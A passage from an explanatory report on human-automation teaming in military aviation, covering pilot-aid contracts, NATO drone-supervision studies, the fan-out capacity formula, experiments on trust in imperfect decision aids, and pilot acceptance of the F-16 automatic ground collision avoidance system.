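The evidence that PACT works is modest. The team demonstrated the system to the Ministry of Defence in March 2001, and a test pilot, Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, repeatedly and successfully flew the missile attacks and the re-routing. The designers had made the mission too hard for a pilot without such help, but they report no comparison with an unaided pilot. They added the disorientation later and worked through it on paper.

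Disorientation is also hardest to detect in the most dangerous case, when the pilot does not know that he is disoriented. He behaves normally and has a normal heart rate, so the system must infer the problem mainly from the aircraft's drift away from its plan. A pilot who has deliberately changed his mind might look much the same to the system. The pilot's advance consent to the rule for shifting authority does not extend to cases where the computer misjudges him, because he cannot consent to those in advance.

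### The NATO study of 2006

The seven-nation study of uncrewed vehicles endorsed PACT as a way for operators to delegate tasks and still keep control. The endorsement was not independent, because Taylor co-wrote the summary chapters with two others. Draper and colleagues also made a broader argument for delegation. Commanders have always handed tasks to intelligent subordinates, and people already know how to do this and when to trust it. An officer who tells a sergeant to hold a bridge sets a goal and some limits, and leaves the rest to the sergeant. Draper and colleagues argued that some responsibility may pass to the machine in the same way, but authority and accountability stay with people.

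The study took the firm position that any autonomous system would still depend on a person to make the final decision to engage a target, because modern enemies often hide among civilians and use deception, which machines are poorly equipped to detect. It quotes Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge, who did not believe that the world would accept "robotic warfare" or combat drones controlled from ten time zones away.

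This fits badly with the study's example of a drone swarm sent to hunt for missile batteries. The swarm's operator has approved an area and a kind of target, but has not looked at any particular battery. If that approval counts as the final decision to engage, the requirement is much weaker than it sounds. If it does not, Draper and colleagues should have ruled the swarm out. They do not say which they mean, but they are clearer about lost communications. A drone that loses its data link must still be able to carry on within its rules of engagement. They give the example of a rule that a drone may use force only with the operator's authorisation. Under that rule, a drone that lost its link could continue to navigate or take photographs, but could not start an attack.

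#### The operator's role

Draper and colleagues describe an "inexorable" trade-off between automation and predictability. Operators therefore need to know how the automation works, which mode it is in and what it will do next. The study recommends that automated functions carry out a task much as the operator would have done. If crews normally climb before they turn, the autopilot should do the same, even if another path is slightly shorter, because a person who has to take over will then find the aircraft where they expect it. Bainbridge had given similar advice about the methods and speed of computers in industrial plants.

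Draper and colleagues also wanted the division of work between person and machine to change with the situation, though designers had usually fixed it in advance. They preferred overlapping abilities, so that either could take a task when the other was overloaded or had failed. They thought future vehicles would make some decisions that nobody had planned, and that operators would have to judge quickly whether these were appropriate. Bainbridge had called such checking impossible when the computer works faster than the person, and a better display solves only part of the problem.

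Passing control from one operator to another is among the riskiest parts of a flight, according to the study. It happens when a shift ends, when a drone passes from one control station to another, or when crew members swap tasks. The two stations may use different equipment, and the two crews may never meet. Draper and colleagues want crews to plan each handover before the mission, use tested checklists, and train for it repeatedly. Handovers are also a risk outside uncrewed vehicles. On the cruiser *Gettysburg*, a new watch later took over without knowing that the ship's IFF was faulty.

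#### Displays, training and trust

A remote operator sees through what the study calls a keyhole. The cameras cover only part of the scene, the picture arrives late, and there is no engine noise or vibration to signal trouble. The study suggests using sound and touch as extra channels. It adds that distance can also help if the display filters information well, because a ground crew may have more bandwidth and more sources of information than a pilot in the air.

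Control stations also lacked a common layout. Cockpits have long placed airspeed, altitude and heading in a standard T-shaped arrangement, so pilots can move between aircraft types without unlearning much. Each drone manufacturer had designed its own station, so operators had to learn each one from scratch. The study called for a standard layout to reduce training costs and errors.

The study recommends preserving operators' skills through regular training and by having them occasionally do critical tasks by hand, even when the machine could do them. It also advises against making operators monitor and steer at the same time. This advice is sound, but it conflicts with the study's aim of having one person run several vehicles, because an operator who is flying one drone by hand for practice is not supervising the others.

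The study's conclusions are weakest on trust. In them, Draper and colleagues advise designers to find out where the automation is likely to fail and to make sure that operators know the consequences. Calibrated trust also requires knowing how often the automation fails and in what conditions, but the conclusions do not recommend measuring this. Draper and colleagues wrote that no integrated theory of how people and automation should work together had yet appeared, and called it a "wicked" problem, meaning one without simple solutions.

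### How many vehicles one person can supervise

According to *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*, a growing body of research has examined how well one operator can control several drones. (UAVs are uncrewed aerial vehicles, or drones.) The number of vehicles that one person can control is known as the fan-out, and there is a simple formula for it:

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

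*NT* is neglect time, the average time that a vehicle continues to perform acceptably without attention. *IT* is interaction time, the average time an operator needs to restore or maintain acceptable performance. If a drone can be left alone for eight minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the operator can deal with eight others like it before the first needs attention again. The fan-out is therefore 8/1 + 1 = 9 drones.

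This is an unrealistic upper limit. With nine drones, the operator is busy every second, and the schedule only works if the drones need help one after another at even intervals. If two need help at once, one must wait, and the operator has no spare time to catch up. The formula also assumes that the operator notices each problem immediately.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that predictions must include these waits, since they could lead to the failure of the whole system. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in course slides of the same title for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarise the three kinds. Interaction wait is the time it takes to understand a problem, solve it and carry out the solution. Queue wait is the time one drone spends waiting while the operator deals with others. Situation awareness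 wait is the time it takes the operator to respond to a new situation. Interaction time already covers the work of solving the problem, so the correction adds the other two waits, *WQ* and *WSA*:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WQ* + *WSA*) + 1

The following figures are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is.

| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Queue wait | Awareness wait | Fan-out |
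|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 8 min | 60 s | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Some waiting | 8 min | 60 s | 20 s | 40 s | 5 |
| Better autopilot | 16 min | 60 s | 20 s | 40 s | 9 |
| Better autopilot, less attentive operator | 16 min | 60 s | 20 s | 160 s | 5 |

In the second row, one minute of waiting cuts the fan-out from nine to five. In the third, a better autopilot doubles the neglect time and restores the fan-out to nine. But an operator who has not attended to a drone for 16 minutes may also take longer to notice that something is wrong with it. If that delay rises from 40 to 160 seconds, the better autopilot brings no gain.

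When Cummings and Mitchell applied the correction in a simulation with several identical, independent drones, predicted capacity fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of lost situation awareness. They also examined management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator objects. This should have shortened both queues and interactions, but delays in awareness still cut capacity by 36 per cent compared with the model without waiting. With the invented figures in the first row, capacity would fall by 36 per cent if the awareness delay were about 41 seconds per interaction, and by 67 per cent if the total wait were about three minutes.

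These percentages come from one simulation and should not be applied to other systems. Real drones may also differ in type or follow the same target, so that one problem creates another. Queue wait grows with the number of drones, so a planner has to measure or simulate it for each team size instead of using a single value in the formula. The finding that capacity depends on the operator's awareness as well as the autopilot's quality seems likely to hold more widely.

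The standard for acceptable performance matters as much as waiting time. Keeping a drone on course may take a minute of attention, while checking whether a vehicle below it is a missile launcher or a lorry may take five. With eight minutes of neglect time and no waiting, fan-out is 8/1 + 1 = 9 for the first task and 8/5 + 1 = 2.6 for the second, so an operator could supervise nine drones on patrol but properly judge targets for only two. A force that buys control stations based on the first number will leave its operators too little time for the decisions that Draper and colleagues wanted people to make.

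### Supervisor or teammate

In 2012, NATO published the proceedings of a Prague workshop as *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems*, a title that still presented people as supervisors of the machines. By 2018 the term had changed to "human-autonomy teaming", the subject of that year's HFM-300 symposium, named after NATO's Human Factors and Medicine panel. A report by the NATO task group HFM-247 was also about human-autonomy teaming, and dealt with collaboration that people can adjust as the work goes on. NATO's later studies of meaningful human control examine what a person in such a team must be able to do.

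The idea predates the phrase. Taylor's pilots were to assign tasks to the computer as they would to a skilled crew member. Draper and colleagues proposed an "artificial cognitive unit" that would share work with the operator as a close partner. More recently, in *From Tools to Teammates*, a study for the Australian Army, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) expect autonomous systems to become as integral to military operations as the soldiers beside them, and so to be "de facto team members" in a functional sense. On this view, a force that keeps treating such systems as mere equipment will fail to reorganise its command around what they can do.

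People often drop the important qualifier "functional" and just say "teammate". Although Draper and colleagues wrote of partnership, they listed the personification of machines among the issues that a theory of uncrewed vehicles had to address. They also held that computers cannot understand what information means, and that an uncrewed vehicle cannot appreciate the effects of lethal force. A sergeant ordered to hold a bridge can ask why, say that the order no longer makes sense, and answer for his actions, whereas a drone can flag only the problems its designers have provided for and cannot be held accountable.

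Soldiers who call a machine a teammate may assume it has a human teammate's other qualities. Human colleagues who are good at one task often show common sense about the next, so people extend trust from one task to another. Doing this with a machine can be a serious mistake. Operators need trust with what Lee and See call high specificity, meaning trust tied to particular functions of the machine, and the word "teammate" is too general to encourage it.

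A reasonable reply is that members of good teams train together, learn each other's weaknesses and check each other's work rather than trusting each other blindly. An army that took the comparison seriously would test operator and machine as a pair and give operators long practice with the machine's failures. The US Army did less than this with Patriot before 2003. The word "tool" can also mislead, because people expect a tool to do the same thing every time, and a system that chooses its own actions will not. Chiou and Lee's proposal to judge a machine by how well it responds to its human partner fits this reply.

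Neither side has much direct evidence about the effect of the word "teammate". Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 serving Australian officers and one senior civilian. Such interviews can show what officers expect of autonomous systems, but not whether calling a system a teammate makes them accept more of its mistakes. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this. Two groups would use the same imperfect aid, described to one group as a tool and to the other as a teammate. The experimenters would then count how often each group followed bad advice. The transparency experiments have instead mostly varied what the machine shows its operator.

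PACT suggests that designers can get most of the benefits of teamwork without calling it teamwork. The pilot and the computer work from the same plan, and the pilot delegates whole tasks instead of single actions. But each contract specifies the task, the level of authority and when that level changes, so a pilot who trusts the computer to release flares has not also agreed to let it fly the aircraft.

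## Experiments with imperfect decision aids

A pilot who lets the computer recommend his route under PACT has to judge before take-off how well he will cope if it recommends the wrong one. Taylor's team reported no measurements of this. Experimental psychologists had a fairly cheap way to measure it. They gave people a decision aid that made mistakes at a set rate and counted how many they caught.

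### Wrong information and wrong recommendations

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, simulated the "sensor-to-shooter" step, in which a headquarters decides which of its units should fire at which target. Eighteen participants studied a map, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it, while also handling radio messages. They sometimes worked unaided and sometimes had one of four aids. An information aid displayed the relevant data, such as distances, but participants had to compare the options themselves. The other three were decision aids. One ranked every possible pairing of enemy and friendly unit, another showed only the best few, and the third recommended a single pairing. The aids were right on either 60 or 80 per cent of trials.

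When the aids were right, participants decided faster than they did alone. With the more reliable aids, wrong recommendations from any of the three decision aids reduced participants' accuracy more than wrong information did. With the less reliable aids, both wrong recommendations and wrong information reduced accuracy.

This is probably because the aids leave different amounts of work to the person. Someone with an information aid still has to compare the options, and may notice while doing so that a distance does not match the map. With a ranked list, the comparison is already done, so a person who accepts it has no answer of their own to check it against. Accepting it also seems sensible when the aid is right four times in five. Even the mildest decision aid had this effect, although it listed every option.

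Participants do not seem to notice the danger. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024), which appears to summarise the same experiment, reports that they trusted the decision aids more and rated their workload higher with the information aid. The same review cites two earlier studies with similar results. Crocoll and Coury found that people with an imperfect aid did better when it gave only status information, and Sarter and Schroeder confirmed this in a flight simulator.

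Some simple arithmetic shows when an imperfect aid is worth having. If *p* is the share of cases in which the aid is right, *a* the person's accuracy in those cases and *b* their accuracy when the aid is wrong, then

overall accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

An aid improves on a person's unaided accuracy *u* only if *p* is greater than (*u* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*), where *p* is the probability that the aid is right, and *a* and *b* are the person's accuracy when it is right and when it is wrong. The values in the table are invented. The unaided person is right 80 per cent of the time. The information aid raises this to 90 per cent when it is right and lowers it to 70 per cent when it is wrong. The recommendation raises it to 95 per cent when right and lowers it to 40 per cent when wrong.

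| Aid is right in | Unaided | Information aid | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of cases | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| 80% of cases | 80% | 86% | 84% |
| 95% of cases | 80% | 89% | 92% |

With these values, the information aid is worth having once it is right half the time, while the recommendation has to be right about 73 per cent of the time. If the unaided person were right 90 per cent of the time, the recommendation would have to reach 91 per cent. A single threshold for all aids is therefore unlikely, although Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier meta-analyses put one at 70 per cent reliability. He points out that this figure averages widely varied studies, and thinks it needs more examination before anyone applies it to identifying vehicles on a battlefield. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) claims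 more narrowly that aids for acquiring and analysing information can still help at 70 per cent reliability, whereas the value of decision aids depends more on whether the person's trust is well calibrated.

The table also gives every mistake equal weight. At 95 per cent reliability, the recommendation produces more correct decisions overall than the information aid. But in cases where the aid is wrong, a person with the recommendation errs 60 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a person with the information aid. If those cases include friendly aircraft, a commander may reasonably prefer the information aid despite its lower overall accuracy.

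Information aids can still do harm, because an aid that only tells people where to look can draw their attention away from the right place. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) describes a test of visual cues in a head-mounted display, which were wrong 17 per cent of the time. It cites a general finding from earlier research that people who depend on an aid tend to err when the aid errs. Professional experience does not remove the problem. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft sooner and better with reliable automation than by hand, but did significantly worse when the automation was imperfect.

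### Seeing an aid make mistakes

People can also give up on an aid too soon. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer.

At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had briefly explained why the aid might err. The explanation was that the aid looked for human shapes, and things such as the shadow of a tree sometimes have a human shape. Students who knew this trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

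The loss of trust is understandable, because the aid's errors are more visible to students than their own. Students notice at once when the aid misses a soldier they can plainly see, but when the aid finds a soldier they missed, they do not realise their mistake unless someone tells them afterwards what was on the slide.

The effect of the explanation is more troubling for designers, because it gave the students a reason to forgive errors but no way of telling which answers were errors. Knowing that shadows can cause the aid to make mistakes would help only someone who could see whether a given slide had a shadow in the wrong place. A general explanation like this may reduce disuse but lead to misuse.

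A flattering label can do similar damage. Randall Spain and James Bliss of Old Dominion University told some participants that their target-detection aid was an "expert" system and others that it was a novice. The university's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009) reports that people with the "expert" were likely to confirm targets it had falsely identified. This is the nearest thing to the missing experiment on calling a machine a "teammate". It does not settle that question, because "expert" describes skill and "teammate" mainly describes a relationship, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the choice of word as harmless.

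The kind of error also matters. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* reports that users adjust their trust more after false alarms than after misses. Yet Rovira and Parasuraman's controllers did worse with automation that tended to miss conflicts than with automation that raised false ones, though the difference was only marginal. If both findings hold, people react more strongly to the less damaging kind of error, probably because a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss.

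### Chen's three levels of transparency

A better explanation would concern the case at hand. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out a model, developed by the US Army Research Laboratory, of what such an explanation should contain. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what an operator should know about a software agent.

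At level 1, the display shows what the agent is doing and plans to do. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning, and level 3 adds the outcome the agent predicts. Suppose an unknown boat is approaching a naval base and the agent proposes to send a drone. A level 1 display shows the drone and its route. Level 2 adds that the agent chose this drone because it is the nearest with a suitable camera. Level 3 adds that the drone should arrive in six minutes, and perhaps that strong winds make this estimate uncertain.

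Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model in a simulated task of this sort. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles in the air, on the ground and at sea. For each mission, the agent recommended a preferred plan A and an alternative plan B, and the participant chose between them. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes the design. Every participant completed 24 scenarios, eight with a level 1 display, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. Alerts during the missions supported plan A in 63 per cent of scenarios, or five in every eight, and plan B in the rest, so a participant who always accepted the agent's first choice would have been wrong in three of every eight.

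Choosing A when A was right counts as correct use, and choosing B when B was right counts as correct rejection. Participants did better on both when the display included the agent's reasoning, with or without its predictions. They made fewer misuse and disuse errors than with the level 1 display. Their trust ratings rose with the full display. Neither addition increased workload or response time, although earlier research had found that extra information increased both.

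The drop in both kinds of error is important because it shows that Mercado's participants became better at telling good advice from bad. More trust alone would prove little, because the agent was wrong equally often in all three conditions, and Dzindolet's students had also come to trust their aid more without good reason.

However, the alerts gave them evidence that the agent had not taken into account, which they could compare with its reasoning. Many operators lack such evidence, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little of it. A level 2 display on their console might have listed the track's flight profile and missing IFF reply as the reasons for the label "anti-radiation missile". Both reasons would have looked sound, and the display might have made the crew more confident.

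#### Whether to show uncertainty

Mercado's full display showed predictions and uncertainty together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Later experiments did, with mixed results. Stowers and colleagues used a similar task, and another group studied a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Barnes and colleagues summarise the findings.

| Experiment | Added to the display | Effect |
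|---|---|---|
| Several vehicles (Stowers) | Uncertainty, on top of all three levels | Better decisions, most clearly in correct rejection; no significant rise in trust |
| Squad robot, first experiment | Reasoning | More trust than with level 1 alone |
| Squad robot, first experiment | Predictions with uncertainty | No improvement in trust |
| Squad robot, second experiment | Predictions | Better situation awareness and more trust |
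| Squad robot, second experiment | Uncertainty | No advantage |

Stowers's result is arguably the best of these, since participants made better decisions without coming to trust the agent more. An operator who learns that a prediction is uncertain ought to reject it more often, but has no reason to trust the agent more. The squad robot may differ because it must react quickly to events, which leaves a soldier little time to interpret a probability. Barnes and colleagues conclude only that researchers still need to find out in which environments and formats displaying uncertainty helps.

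In another of the laboratory's simulations, operators supervised a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Short written explanations reduced misuse, but superfluous information hurt performance. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines the same relationship between the amount of information and complacency. Wang and colleagues simulated a robot that explained its decisions in text messages. In their preliminary results, people who understood the basis of a decision were less likely to follow a bad one and less likely to ignore a low-ability robot when it was right.

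Most of this evidence comes from one laboratory and its partners. Chen and Barnes helped create the model and co-wrote the summary that judges its main claims confirmed. They reported the mixed findings on uncertainty plainly, which adds to their credibility, but independent replication would be more valuable.

### Do the results hold in real work?

The experiments consistently show that help with choosing an action, a late stage of a task, is useful when it is right and harmful when it is wrong. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. They ranked conditions by degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more within a stage or takes on a later stage. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people had poorer situation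 awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the trade-off when professional operators ran a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant. They doubted that a pattern from simpler laboratory tasks could guide the design of such workplaces. Wickens and colleagues replied the same year in a paper with the blunt title *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

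Many laboratory participants are students who have just learned a simplified task and have only the aid to go on. Plant operators have years of training, written procedures, colleagues in the same room and hundreds of other instruments, so they may well notice a failure that a student would miss. But studies with professional crews are expensive and usually small, so finding no effect in one is weak evidence that there is none.

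If other resources protected the plant operators, the trade-off should return wherever those resources are missing. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a radar picture, one minute to decide and no direct link to its headquarters. Its crew were trained soldiers with a real weapon, but their resources were closer to those of laboratory participants than of plant operators. A ship's operations room with working data links and an experienced team is closer to the plant. The meta-analysis is therefore probably a better guide to isolated crews under time pressure than to military work in general.

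### Two studies of pilots from 2025

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, doing four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

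The aviators used the automation about equally often in both conditions. The trust they reported before or after a trial did not predict how much they used it. The task made more difference, as they chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Greater use of the automation went with better scores, but the aviators did not report lower workload.

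Lee and See had already said that trust guides reliance without completely determining it, and in this study there was little sign that it guided reliance at all. But the sample was only 17 people, and five minutes may have been too short for them to notice differences in reliability, which the experimenters set by adjusting how quickly and precisely the automation performed. The results are a good reason not to substitute trust questionnaires for watching what operators do, but they are much weaker evidence that pilots in general are indifferent to reliability.

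In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (2025), Scielzo and Lin report a different result. They put 14 people with military flying experience and 14 novices in an F-16 simulator with a cockpit tablet that controlled four drones. In each of four missions against enemy air defences, participants had to sort five radar contacts into real targets and decoys. The tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat any score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack.

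When the scores were misleading, participants classified fewer contacts correctly. Their average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.37 in missions with mostly bad advice and 3.82 in those with mostly good advice. They could call up each drone's own readings to check the combined score, but accuracy still fell. Pilots scored higher than novices on a questionnaire about general willingness to trust technology, but they were also 17 years older on average, so flying experience may not be the reason.

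Scielzo and Lin also conclude that the first few recommendations in a mission set an operator's trust, which then changes little when accuracy changes. This would matter for a system that works well in the opening hours of a war and badly once the enemy adapts. However, their description of the missions is inconsistent. According to the table of conditions, the aid gave bad advice throughout the third mission and began well in the fourth, but the text reverses the two. Until they resolve this, the finding is only a plausible hypothesis. Participants were also told whether each decision had been correct, and operators in combat often are not. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, a training and simulation company that funded the study and developed some of the technology used in it.

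Neither study used a machine-learning aid, and the experimenters controlled the errors in both, as they had in the older work. A real image classifier may fail in clusters, for instance when snow covers vehicles it learned to recognise in the desert. Its designers may also be unable to give the kind of one-sentence explanation that Dzindolet's students received. Field evidence on pilots' trust in the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system and survey experiments on AI and national security fill part of this gap.

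### Principles for designers

If a wrong choice would have grave consequences and there is time to think, the evidence favours an aid that organises information and leaves the comparison to the operator. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman similarly advised designers who cannot guarantee a fully reliable decision aid to offer information support, or tools for inspecting the raw data. The F-16 study suggests that inspection tools are the weaker option, because people under pressure may not use a tool they are free to ignore. Neither option is much use against a ballistic missile, because the operator's comparison takes too long.

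Explanations should be brief and specific to the recommendation on the screen, and operators need another source to check them against. The experiments do not support a general rule that systems should show as much information as possible or always display uncertainty. They also give no reason to design for higher trust, since trust can rise without the aid becoming more reliable.

A buyer cannot tell from an aid's overall accuracy how well its operators perform when it is wrong, which is the value *b* in the earlier formula. To measure this, testers have to observe people using the aid when it fails, and a good aid seldom fails. The experiments therefore used aids that were often wrong, in at least one case in ten and, in the F-16 study, in about half. Operators who meet an error every few minutes will be on guard, but a Patriot crew that might never have seen one was not, so trials with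 frequent errors probably make operators look better than they will be in service. Testers can reduce this distortion by recruiting many operators and giving each a long run of correct advice followed by a single mistake. Forty operators would then provide forty observations, all from people with good reason to trust the aid.

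## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted many of its F-16 fighters with software that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It activates so rarely that most pilots had to decide whether to trust it without having experienced it. Pilots met it with "fierce resistance", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators. A few years later, almost all the pilots in a long-running field study trusted it.

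The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, is designed to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, too busy to notice, or unconscious after a hard turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to such accidents.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) explains why warnings were not enough. They often came when there was no danger, so pilots switched them off. Pilots who heard a genuine warning might misunderstand it or fly the wrong manoeuvre, and unconscious pilots could not respond at all. A Pentagon safety council found in 2005–06 that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite numerous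 warning systems. The laboratory experiments support leaving the choice of action to a person when there is time to think, but a pilot about to hit the ground has no such time and may be unconscious.

Engineers had been working on automatic recovery since 1984, with little money. Combat systems took priority, and some people in the Air Force believed that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak", according to interviews by Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*.

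### How it works

The computer uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain. It projects the flight path and compares it with a profile of the nearby ground taken from the map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed. On the head-up display, two arrowheads called chevrons move towards each other as the ground approaches and meet when the recovery begins.

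The pilot can switch the system off, and Defence Blog reports that there is also an override. The pilot is therefore on the loop unless they lose consciousness, which puts them out of the loop.

The designers worked to three requirements, in order of priority: the system must do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, it must not impede the pilot, and it must avoid collisions. Taken literally, this order means that designers should accept an occasional crash if preventing it would require repeatedly interrupting pilots who are in no danger. Such interruptions would themselves reduce safety, because a pilot who finds the system a nuisance will switch it off.

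To find out what counts as a nuisance, the engineers asked test pilots to fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Time was a better measure than height above the ground, which previous designers had used, because a height that is comfortable in level flight can be fatal in a steep dive. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still miss the ground.

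### An early and a late trigger

An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots loses about 380 feet of height every second. The 5 g pull out of the dive uses 600 feet. If the F-16 first needs one second to roll upright, the recovery must begin at least 980 feet above the ground, about 2.6 seconds before the aircraft would otherwise crash.

If *v* is the rate of descent, *m* the margin in seconds before that last moment, and *e* the amount by which the ground is higher than the computer believes, then

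clearance = *vm* − *e*

The table assumes that the ground is 300 feet higher than the computer's estimate and that an alert pilot would begin the same recovery two seconds before the last moment.

| Margin | Height at trigger, as computed | Effect on an alert pilot | Actual clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2,880 ft | Interrupted 3 s too early | 1,600 ft |
| 1.5 s | 1,550 ft | None; the pilot has already pulled up | 270 ft |
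| 0.5 s | 1,170 ft | None; the pilot has already pulled up | None; the aircraft crashes |

In this example, any margin between 0.8 and 2 seconds saves the aircraft without bothering the pilot. Below 0.8 seconds the error in the map is fatal, and above 2 seconds the computer acts before the pilot would. The system can therefore trigger late only if its data are good. Niedober and colleagues report that the engineers treated the 1.5 seconds as the total allowable error in the map, the sensors and the prediction of the recovery. The first version used a radar altimeter to measure its distance from the ground, and the stored map replaced it in the early 1990s.

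The late trigger also solves the problem of detecting when a pilot is incapacitated, which Taylor's team had approached with sensors for brain activity and heart rate. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by the time Auto-GCAS acts, so failure to do so is sufficient reason for the computer to take over, whatever the cause.

### What the test pilots thought

Before the system entered service, Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown it. When asked for the highest level of automation they would accept, 64 per cent chose level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts and then informs the person. This is a high level for people trained to rely on themselves.

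Eleven of the pilots also marked on a graph how their trust compared with what the system could do. They tended to start with too little trust and end just below the ideal line. However, they were judging their own calibration.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) found that pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the warning from the chevrons, and a recovery manoeuvre much like the one they had learned in training. The NATO study of uncrewed vehicles had similarly advised making automated functions behave as the operator would.

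The pilots disagreed about the chevrons. Some valued them for giving pilots the chance to pull up before the computer did, while others feared that colleagues would use them to judge how low they could go. Three of the 15 said that having the system would change how pilots fly, and one admitted to being more comfortable flying lower with it. Many spoke of the benefit to other pilots without mentioning their own safety. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped to develop a system may be biased in its favour, and that interviews cannot establish causes.

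### Three years in the squadrons

In *Trust Research in AFRL* (2021), Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises a larger field study that ran from 2015 to 2018 and sampled about 500 operational F-16 pilots.

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
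| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain. Some units flew with it off, and others switched it off for formation flying or when flying close to another aircraft to inspect it for damage. Koltai and colleagues had heard false rumours, which circulated even before the system entered service, that it did not work. These were based on crashes of aircraft that did not have it installed.

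Errors did less damage to trust when pilots had an explanation for them. In first-year interviews for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), pilots tended to blame faults on hardware rather than on the system itself. They also said that activations did not harm a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. This probably mattered in a profession that prizes competence, because a pilot who feared ridicule after a rescue would have a reason to leave the system off.

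According to Lyons, the turning point was a video from 5 May 2016, when a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight and Auto-GCAS rolled his F-16 upright and pulled it out of its dive. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the published head-up display recording and counts the event as the fourth confirmed save. Lyons said the video was "kind of legendary" by the third year of the study. The pilot, a student, later visited the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to Air Force Reserve Command, he and squadron members met in an auditorium named after a squadron pilot who died in 2001 in an F-16 without the system.

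Pilots can also start a similar recovery by pressing a button in the cockpit. In *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, the flight surgeon Rocky Jedick describes being in an F-16 that rolled upside down at about 20,000 feet and began a steep dive before the pilot pressed the button. Instructors told pilots to use it in training to learn what the manoeuvre felt like without nearly crashing.

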